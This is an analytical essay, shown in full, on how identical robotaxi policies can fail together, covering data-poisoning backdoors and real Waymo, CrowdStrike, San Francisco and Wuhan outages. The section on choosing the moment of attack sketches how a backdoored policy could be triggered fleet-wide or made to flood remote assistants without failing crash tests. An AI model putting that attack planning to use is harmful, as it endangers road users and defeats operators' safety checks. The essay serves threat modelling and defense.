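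The operator may also filter the record out, but checking who sent it is not enough. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that valid credentials show that a message came from an enrolled vehicle, not that its contents are true. Medam was writing about warnings that vehicles send one another, but the same limit applies to uploads. Someone reviewing the 323 robot episodes would probably notice three in which the arm never attempted the task. People can't review millions of miles of driving a week that way, and Bühler and Schutera leave open how few bad episodes an auditor could detect. Hiding the poison can make it less effective, though. When Kalra and colleagues replaced the red square with a less conspicuous patch of visual noise, the policy accelerated 80% of the time instead of 96%.

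If the record enters training, whether honest data outweighs it may depend mostly on how many poisoned examples there are. Researchers have measured this step better than the others, although mostly outside driving. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

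Testing may catch the fault before release, but a tester looking only at ordinary scores would have missed it in the driving game, where the poisoned policy averaged 839 points and the clean one 841. Even a tester who knew the trigger could underestimate the danger. When Kalra and colleagues showed the red square to a poisoned policy at 100 random moments in each game, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they instead chose moments when the policy strongly favored an action other than accelerating, the average fell to about −4,700. No study here put a poisoned policy through a full commercial release process, such as Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria, or tested it with a separate safety layer on board.

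Finally, later training may overwrite the fault. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) further trained several backdoored robot models on clean data. They scored each backdoor by roughly the share of otherwise successful runs that the trigger spoiled. A classic data-poisoning backdoor scored only 7.8% afterwards, whereas one planted by someone with full control of the original base model scored 95.3%. Huang and colleagues' backdoor, which also depended on control of the training, weakened slowly. The robot completed the attacker's task in 86% of runs at first and 73% after 5,000 further training steps. Clean training also gradually weakened the backdoor in the language models.

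The 7.8% figure is the most relevant one for an attacker who can only supply data, and it suggests that many such backdoors would not last. But all these tests used clean data for the later training. A fleet operator that has not discovered the poisoned records may keep them in the pool, and *SOP*'s learner is designed to keep drawing on older data. The next version would then learn from the same bad records.

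## Whether identical policies make identical mistakes

Once a fault is in the weights, every car running that version has it. A car goes wrong, though, only when its sensors deliver an input that the policy handles badly. If $F_\theta$ is the set of inputs to which a policy with weights $\theta$ responds wrongly, then car $i$ errs at time $t$ only when

$$o_{i,t} \in F_\theta$$

Two cars with the same weights have the same $F_\theta$ but rarely receive the same observation $o$. A whole fleet can therefore share a fault that only a few cars ever show.

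On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out of the centre turn lane into the lane beside it. The first car came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and then the second car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo traced both collisions to the same error: the software mispredicted the motion of a pickup that stayed out of line with the truck towing it.

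This is the clearest support for the premise that identical copies make the same mistakes in similar situations. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake about the same object, and the first collision did nothing to prevent the second. But this is only two cars, and Waymo did not report whether any of its other cars passed the tow truck safely.

### What it means to recall every car

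Waymo then recalled the software of 444 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) puts the share of them with the defect at 100%, but describes encounters that could cause such a collision as exceptionally rare. Both can be true because Waymo chose which cars to include by checking what software each one had, so every car on the list had the fault, even if few encounters could trigger it. In a recall over a mechanical part, the percentage can be much lower, because a bad batch of bolts may have gone into only some of the cars.

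A May 2025 recall also involved a shared fault that few vehicles showed, over a much longer period. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles, again 100% defective, whose software could drive them into chains, gates and similar barriers. It lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, so at most about 1.3% of the defective cars had a listed collision in those two years.

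Those 16 collisions may not all have had the same cause. Waymo blamed either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to it. A recall can group several faults under one description, so the number of collisions indicates only roughly how often any one fault occurs.

### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in several places stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December.

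Waymo's filing with NHTSA attributes the fault to a software update interacting with older features. The software had long included features to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older features then made it drive on.

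By this account, the August release introduced the failure, although part of the cause was already present in the vehicles. Waymo stated that the behaviour "only manifested" with that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The 5 November release made staying still for a school bus take priority over getting out of the way. This kind of fault is hard to find in advance because testing the older features alone, with the older predictions, would have shown nothing wrong.

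NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a single media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the far side. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. The agency treated one car's error as evidence about all the others, which makes sense when they run the same software.

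The Austin school district had more data, because it has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations are outside its count. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos cover the period from 19 August, about four weeks before most cars had the faulty release, so some of the violations may have had another cause.

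Most encounters with school buses went well even while the whole fleet had the fault. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Carrier Management, 2026). If the true number of violations was twice what Austin recorded, the failure rate would have been around one encounter in a thousand. This estimate is rough because few other districts are likely to have had a camera on every bus.

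### Violations after the fix

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the last violation was on 14 November and the new release did not reach every car until the 17th. The five violations therefore don't prove that the fix failed.

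The later violations are harder to explain away. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. In December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, and a transport official said two or three more violations followed. Such a test could easily miss the problem. If a fault appears once in a thousand encounters, a hundred ordinary encounters have only about a one in ten chance of revealing it.

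The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, examined the 12 January violation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

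To someone watching from the street, this would have looked like the failures of the previous autumn, but the immediate cause was a human error in an office more than a thousand miles away. Similar behaviour by two cars is therefore weak evidence that they share a policy fault unless someone also checks why each car acted as it did.

The federal investigations are unfinished. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March 2026, and it was still investigating in November. That month NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a fix was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had received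 no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

Assistant Chief Pickford of the Austin school police told the Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning," whereas human drivers, in his experience, tend not to reoffend after a ticket. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because it sets individual drivers against an entire fleet, and most individuals would be unlikely to get two tickets in one semester anyway. But Pickford was right about how correction works. A ticket can change how a human driver behaves, but no Waymo, including the one that committed the violation, will drive differently until the company changes the shared software.

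### The freeway work zones

In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed freeway work zones and keep driving at speed. The filing with NHTSA again listed 100% of the recalled cars as defective. It describes 13 entries and mentions other events without giving a number. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

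Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix entries, then lifted the restriction once it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. In the Bay Area entries that followed, the software either did not recognise the work zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. The improvements had prevented one way of reaching the faulty set of inputs but not another.

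The 13 entries were spread over more than five weeks, but 12 of them fell on two days. If 13 unrelated entries had fallen on random days between 11 April and 18 May, the chance of seven or more sharing a day would have been about one in two million. The entries probably clustered because a work zone stays in place for hours, so one car after another can meet much the same cones and signs. Waymo did not specify how many separate work zones were involved. In the tow truck case, too, the second collision was possible only because the pickup was still on the road.

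Nothing in these filings suggests poisoning. Waymo's explanations all describe ordinary engineering errors, and none of the faults stopped the fleet at once, unlike the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages, in which many robotaxis stopped together.

| Fault | Cars with the faulty software | Failures listed by Waymo | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mispredicted a towed pickup | 444 | 2 collisions | Several minutes |
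| Drove into chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Two years |
| Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Seven weeks |
| Entered freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Five weeks |

### Why copies with the same fault behave differently

The low counts support an objection to the premise that identical policies make identical mistakes. No two robotaxis are ever in exactly the same situation, and small differences may be enough to keep most of a fleet from failing.

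In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about several ways the school bus incidents might have differed. It requested the software and hardware version of each car involved in an incident, the car's exact location, whether it was operating in a degraded state, and what help it had from remote staff. The agency also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, and whether Waymo's approach to them varied by location.

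Hardware matters because different sets of cameras and lidars produce different data from the same scene. Dirt on a lens can similarly change what a single car detects. Position matters too. The Atlanta car approached its bus from a side street, while the Austin car in the NTSB's account faced the bus from the opposite direction. Other faults occur only on certain kinds of road. The flooding fault in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) affected driving on faster roads, where cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

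Two cars with the same weights can behave differently if one has a newer map. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* defines the recalled cars by both their software and their map. But all the cars in a city may have the same map and therefore the same map error.

Some policies also vary by design. Many robot policies start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. In one task in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), a robot had to get past three levels of obstacles without hitting any. The paper reports that a single trained policy took a wide range of routes when started from 300 different noise vectors, although its weights never changed. The paper proposes choosing one noise vector that works well and using it every time. If an operator put the same vector in every robot, the robots might perform better, but robots in the same situation would also be more likely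 to make the same mistake.

How much do such differences reduce the failure correlation? Suppose a car's chance of failing on a given day, $P$, depends on which version the fleet is running, and that the cars otherwise meet unrelated situations. The chance that two given cars both fail is then the average of $P^2$, and the formula for the failure correlation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

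where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $P$ over the versions the fleet might be running. Twelve citations among 3,067 cars in 51 days is about one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car. Say a new release has an even chance of containing a fault like that, and otherwise contains none. The correlation is then only about 0.00004, and across the whole fleet it raises the variance in daily citations by about 12%. If the fault instead made each car fail on one day in ten, the correlation would be about 0.05 and the variance about 160 times what it would be for independent failures.

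The objection is therefore strong against faults like the school-bus one. Every car had the fault, but it appeared so rarely that daily citation counts would have looked much like those from unrelated errors. The calculation leaves out unrecorded violations. It also assumes that cars do not run into the same trouble together, although they seem to have done so at the work zones.

### Why a backdoor may vary less

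Small differences between cars matter most when an input is near the edge of the faulty set. Imagine a policy that drives on whenever some internal score $s$ is above zero, in a situation where it ought to stop. Dirt, viewing angle and random sampling shift the score a little from car to car. If those shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a given copy makes the mistake is

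$$P_{\text{err}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. When $s$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, about 60% of copies err and the rest stop correctly. When $s$ is three times $\sigma$, 99.9% of them err.

Accidental faults can occur at any distance from the boundary between situations the software handles correctly and those it gets wrong. The towed pickup may have been far from that boundary, since both cars known to have encountered it made the same mistake. In the school-bus encounters, small differences seem to have determined whether the software calculated that the car was in the way.

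A backdoor differs from an accidental fault because training directly rewards the wrong response. Each training pass over the poisoned records pushes the score further from zero, until the policy gives the attacker's response with high confidence. An attacker can also choose a trigger that stands out from the rest of the scene, so a smeared lens or a different lane position has little effect. Copies that encounter such a trigger should therefore respond more uniformly than copies that encounter an accidental fault.

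That is a prediction based on how training works, and testing it would require comparing many copies under both kinds of fault. The poisoning experiments are consistent with it. The robot arm trained on three poisoned episodes failed every time it received the trigger word, and in the driving game the conspicuous red square worked more reliably than the fainter patch of noise.

Road conditions are less favourable to the attacker than those in either experiment. A van may half hide the sticker, or the camera may capture it from an angle that the poisoned records didn't include. Cars that respond identically may also cause different amounts of harm, since one that accelerates on an empty street may hit nothing.

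## What makes failures happen at the same moment

Even if every copy of a policy responds to a trigger in the same way, the copies fail together only if they meet the trigger at about the same time. The number of machines that fail before the operator can react is roughly

$$S = N \times e \times q \times P_{\text{err}}$$

$N$ is the size of the fleet, and $e$ is the exposed share, the fraction of the fleet running the faulty version when someone finds the fault. $q$ is the fraction of those machines that meet the trigger before the operator can respond. $P_{\text{err}}$ is again the chance that a copy makes the mistake when it meets the trigger.

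During most of Waymo's school-bus trouble, $e$ was close to 1, but the citations came only about once every four days. A fault can stop much of a fleet only if something triggers it in most of the machines within minutes or hours. An update, a citywide event or the loss of a service they all use can do that.

### A faulty file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon program runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread despite this small percentage because many of the computers belonged to organisations that run critical services.

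The fault was an accidental error in ordinary code, but the update was distributed much like one for a vehicle fleet, with one company sending the same file to every machine over a network. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small content files, which define the suspicious behaviour the installed program looks for, went out without those stages, and customers could not delay them.

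The fault entered through the slow channel, in version 7.11 of the program, released on 28 February 2024. This version could inspect how Windows programs communicate with one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every content file in that time had a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning that any value would do, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

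The 19 July file was the first to require a particular value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's validation software passed it because that software was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. When Windows next notified Falcon of a communication between programs, Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

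CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If all 8.5 million machines received it in that time, it reached about 109,000 a minute. Computers that were offline that whole time were unaffected, as were Mac and Linux machines. The computers that had already crashed still needed repair, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike's investigators found that several safeguards had each missed the same error. The company now checks the number of inputs both when it builds the program and while the program runs. It also began testing every field with non-wildcard values. Content files now go to a small group of machines first and to wider groups only if no problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive the files.

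The faulty code had already been through a staged release, which did not expose the fault because no file had yet used that part of the code. A robotaxi's driving policy could have a similar fault that stays hidden until a smaller, faster update, such as a new map or a list of closed roads, produces an input the policy handles badly. Distributing new policies more slowly would not prevent this if maps still reached every car at once.

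An update that makes cars fail as soon as they load it is less dangerous, at least when the operator releases it gradually. Waymo's June 2026 release reached only about 300 cars a day on average, so an obvious fault would probably have appeared while most of the fleet still had the old version.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to Waymo's remote assistants, who can confirm that it is safe to proceed but do not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and formed a backlog.

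Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening they were meeting more dark junctions, and they were sending more requests than the assistants could handle. Cars waiting for an answer stood in junctions and traffic lanes.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes two minutes to answer and the fleet normally sends 20 requests a minute, about 40 assistants are busy at any moment. Those two figures are assumptions, and Waymo's own may be quite different. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 70 assistants are busy is only about one in 90,000.

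Those 70 people can answer 35 requests a minute. If a blackout raises the number of requests from 20 to 30 a minute, the average wait is still only about two seconds. At 40 a minute, the team falls behind. The number of cars waiting after $t$ minutes is then roughly

$$Q(t) = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests arriving per minute, $c$ is the number of assistants and $\mu$ is the number each can answer per minute. With $\lambda = 40$, $c = 70$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After two hours 600 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 17 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the team needs another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

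The real queue may have grown faster than this, since stopped cars create unusual situations for the cars behind them, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculates that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. If one car is blocking three others, an assistant should free that one first, but a system that treats every car as independent may have no way to find it. Smith also raises the possibility that the cars rejected the assistants' advice.

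The number of cars that stalled is uncertain. Local News Matters put it at more than 1,500, which would be about half of the 3,067 cars Waymo had recalled nationwide that month, so the figure may count some cars more than once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

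The city's emergency managers also had to wait as they tried to clear the streets. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge of requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

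Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The incident therefore only partly supports the fourth premise. It confirms that one event can affect a whole city's robotaxis at once, but the cars could generally cross dark junctions. The immediate problem was a cautious rule that referred too many of them to the same small group of people.

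Waymo adopted the rule early on, when its fleet was smaller, and found that it worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain said the company could now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, and that the cars would then not need to contact an assistant at dark signals.

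That should prevent the same queue from forming in the next blackout, though an earthquake or a flood could still produce a surge of requests for other reasons. The new message is also risky because it quickly reaches every car, much as CrowdStrike's content files reach its customers' computers. If Waymo wrongly told the fleet that signals were out across a city, many cars could misjudge junctions with working signals at the same time, unless each car checked the message against what its cameras detected.

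### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, one of the service's main cities. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said the outage had affected at least 100 cars. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police recorded no injuries.

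In Wuhan, as in San Francisco, the help lines were hardest to reach when the most people needed them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that the passenger called customer service repeatedly without an answer. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the fast traffic alongside. Another rider made more than 20 calls before getting through, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

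The police attributed the outage to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the driving software, Baidu's servers or the network between them. Press accounts describe cars that lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution.

Some evidence supports the press version. After about half an hour, an automated voice told the passenger on the ring road that there was a "network issue". A customer service agent gave another passenger the same explanation, although that car's screen showed an abnormality in the driving system as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communications breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. If the policy had been at fault, about 100 cars on different roads would have had to meet a trigger on the same evening.

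The lost connection remains the most likely explanation, but none of this evidence comes from a published investigation. Zhu was reasoning from the pattern of failures. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states the lost connection as fact but cites no source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from late November, also gives no cause.

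The outage also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. Three ministries called for nationwide inspections on 14 April, according to Hu's *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*. China also suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, so no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter another city (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and then resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

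Apollo Go's own return to Wuhan was slower, and in August it was partial at best. Early that month, users could hail cars again in three districts, mostly on simpler roads away from the centre. In one of those districts, the app accepted orders but users waited a long time without getting a car. By late November, according to Huxiu, local authorities were describing the activity in Wuhan's economic development zone as road tests to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

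Since 18 August, the terms for Baidu's Apollo Go have listed network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks that riders accept when they book, FintecDaily reported.

### When stopping does the harm

If the press accounts are right, the cars in Wuhan stopped because Baidu had designed them to stop when they lost their connection. Nobody can monitor or help a disconnected car, so stopping is meant to put it in a minimal risk condition. But an engineer who tests this rule on one car at a time would never see what happens to a city when a hundred cars stop in live lanes together.

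Under a fixed rule to stop when the connection fails, the small differences that keep some cars from showing a shared fault also have little effect. The rule applies to every car that loses its connection, whatever its cameras detect. In the formula for $S$, $P_{\text{err}}$ is then close to 1, and $q$ is also close to 1 if all the cars use the same servers.

Under SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith argues that this condition needs a "floor", a minimum standard for what counts as reaching it. If a car just pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not have stopped, and waits for a remote assistant to answer, Smith thinks it is arguably Level 3. At that level, the design relies on a person who is ready to take over. A floor would press companies to build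 cars that can leave the lane unaided.

Zhu similarly said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. China's draft national safety standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, would require the onboard system to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to iFeng.

A rule like that would make the loss of a cloud service much less harmful. It would help less against a poisoned policy, because the car might use the same policy to find its way to the kerb. Protection against both would require a fallback that depends on neither the network nor the main policy. Making cars less ready to stop also adds a risk, since a car that keeps driving after losing contact may have some other fault that nobody can now detect.

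### How an attacker could choose the moment

Nothing published about the outages in San Francisco and Wuhan suggests that poisoned data caused them, and none of the poisoning experiments described earlier tried to trigger many machines at once. The claims in this section about what a poisoned policy could do by each route are therefore inferences from how triggers work.

An attacker who wants a whole fleet to fail together would do better to plant a backdoor that stays dormant until every vehicle has the update, and then trigger it through something that reaches them faster than the update did. If the backdoor made cars fail as soon as they loaded the update, testers would probably find it, and if they didn't, the first cars to receive the update would reveal it. For robots that take instructions in words, the trigger could be a phrase in a message that the operator sends to all of them.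 But an attacker who can write the operator's messages may have easier ways to cause trouble, so the method makes most sense if the phrase can enter from outside, for example through a customer's order.

A more natural way to synchronize the failures is to use an event that many machines see at once, but the trigger has to be rare in the training data, which rules out rain, and still appear in many places at the chosen time. Stickers on road signs are rare, but the attacker would need many of them, and someone might notice them being put up. An image shown on digital billboards across a city at the same minute would meet both requirements, provided that the policy responded to it at a distance and from different angles.

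An attacker who chooses the trigger in this way can also choose when the failures happen. An accidental fault appears whenever its conditions arise, perhaps at 4 a.m. or when only a tenth of the fleet has the new version. An attacker can wait until $e$ is close to 1, pick a trigger that makes $q$ large, and use enough poisoned records to make $P_{\text{err}}$ large. If every one of Waymo's 4,488 cars had the fault, half of them met the trigger within an hour, and the backdoor worked nine times out of ten, about 2,000 cars would fail in that hour. The attacker could also choose the evening rush or a night when a storm was already keeping emergency crews busy.

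Waiting is risky for the attacker because the next update might weaken or remove the backdoor, or something resembling the trigger could activate it by chance and expose it early. An outside attacker may also not know which version the cars are running. These problems favour a trigger that the attacker can produce at short notice over one tied to a distant date.

A poisoned policy might overload the company's remote-assistance team, even though it couldn't disconnect the servers. A backdoor would only have to make cars ask for confirmation more often. In the earlier example, the team falls behind once requests rise from 20 a minute to more than 35. Across 3,000 cars, the extra 15 a minute is one more request per car every three hours and 20 minutes. Each request would look like ordinary caution, so a test that counts crashes and traffic violations would miss the fault. This seems to be the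 least conspicuous way for a small change in the weights to block a city's streets, and it would be sensible to add a limit on remote-assistance requests to the tests that a new version must pass.

### What a second driving model would not have fixed

If a lost cloud connection caused Apollo Go's outage in Wuhan, running a different driving model in half the cars would not have prevented it, even if another team had trained that model on other data. Both halves would have lost the connection together and followed the rule to stop. Baidu would have needed separate servers and network links for different groups of cars, or cars that could get off the road safely without any connection. A second model could have kept half the fleet moving only if the "system failure" turns out to have been in the driving software.

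In San Francisco, a second model would have helped only to the extent that it sent fewer requests for confirmation at dark signals, because its requests would have joined the same queue. More assistants could have handled more requests before a backlog formed. Letting the cars cross without confirmation reduced the number of requests.

In the CrowdStrike outage, Mac and Linux machines kept working because they differed from the Windows machines in the component that failed. Two robotaxis whose models have different weights may still share maps, servers, remote staff and a stopping rule, and a failure in any of these can stop both.

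## How independent human drivers really are

Human errors aren't fully independent, since icy bridges, holiday drinking and badly designed junctions affect everyone who encounters them. The argument about fleets depends only on the weaker claim that no shared cause makes a large fraction of human drivers fail together.

Suppose 4,000 human drivers each fail on one day in 1,000 on average, like the cars in the earlier example, and storms triple everyone's risk on ten days a year. There would be about four failures on an ordinary day and about 11 on a stormy one. The correlation between drivers' failures would be about 0.0001, which makes the variance in daily failures 38% higher than if drivers failed independently. For a million drivers, the same correlation multiplies the variance by 97, but a stormy day still has only three times as many failures as an ordinary one.

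The worst day for human drivers therefore depends on how much a shared cause can raise each driver's risk. A storm might triple it. A backdoor that works nine times out of ten would raise a car's risk 900-fold, from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10, if the car met the trigger.

### What a lost hour of sleep does

Each spring, clocks in most of the US go forward by an hour, and millions of people lose sleep on the same night. Fritz, VoPham and colleagues (2020) studied the effect in *A Chronobiological Evaluation of the Acute Effects of Daylight Saving Time*, using records of 732,835 fatal crashes between 1996 and 2017. They estimated the usual seasonal pattern, then compared the five workdays after the clock change with the rest of the year. Fatal crashes were 6% more frequent on those days (95% confidence interval 3% to 9%), which is about 28 extra crashes a year.

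In 2007 the US moved the clock change from the first Sunday in April to the second Sunday in March, and the increase in crashes moved with it, which helped to rule out the season as the explanation. Crashes rose by 5% after midday as well as by 9% before it, so darker mornings probably weren't the only cause. The increase was 8% in the west of a time zone and 4% in the east, which fits an explanation based on sleep, since people near the western edges already sleep less.

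Martín-Olalla (2020), in *Traffic accident increase attributed to Daylight Saving Time doubled*, argued in reply that the effect had grown sharply after 2007. Fritz and colleagues had estimated the effect at 5% before 2007 and 8% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. *A systematic review of epidemiological studies into daylight-saving time & health*, which covers 157 studies, agrees that fatal crashes rise in the US but notes that traffic accidents do not increase everywhere.

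Few shared causes affect as many drivers at once as the clock change. Yet it raises fatal crashes by only 6% in one week of the year. With roughly 80 fatal crashes per weekday across the country, that increases the variance in the daily count by only about 0.5%.

Location seems to have a much larger effect. In Waymo's safety data, the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury-causing crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Street layout and traffic density probably explain much of the gap. But a dangerous junction raises the average through separate crashes over many years, not many crashes on one day. Bad weather and holidays can bunch crashes together, but the New York records used in the Manhattan study never show more than about 30 accidents at once.

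### Why human errors stay scattered

Nobody can change every driver's habits overnight. A driving school teaches a few pupils at a time, and a new traffic law may need years of fines and reminders. The clock change reaches everyone at once, but it makes people tired without altering what they know about driving. Fritz and colleagues found that the increase in crashes after it had largely disappeared by the following week.

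Drivers also respond to the same hazard in different ways. In fog, some slow to a crawl, some follow the tail lights ahead, and some stay home. These differences can cause crashes, but they make it unlikely that everyone will make the same mistake. Drivers in one place sometimes do, as when five human drivers passed the Austin school bus along with the Waymo car, perhaps because some were copying the vehicle in front.

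A navigation app is the closest thing human drivers have to a fleet update. One company can reroute thousands of drivers within minutes, and a wrong map could send them all towards the same closed road. Most would presumably stop when they saw the barrier. No study cited here measures how much such apps make drivers' crashes correlated.

Driver-assistance software could create a stronger link because it acts on the steering and brakes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes partial automation, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, as widely available. It warns that many drivers who are supposed to supervise these systems trust them too much. A bad update to one of these systems could make many drivers' errors much less independent.

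### What the shared policy offers in return

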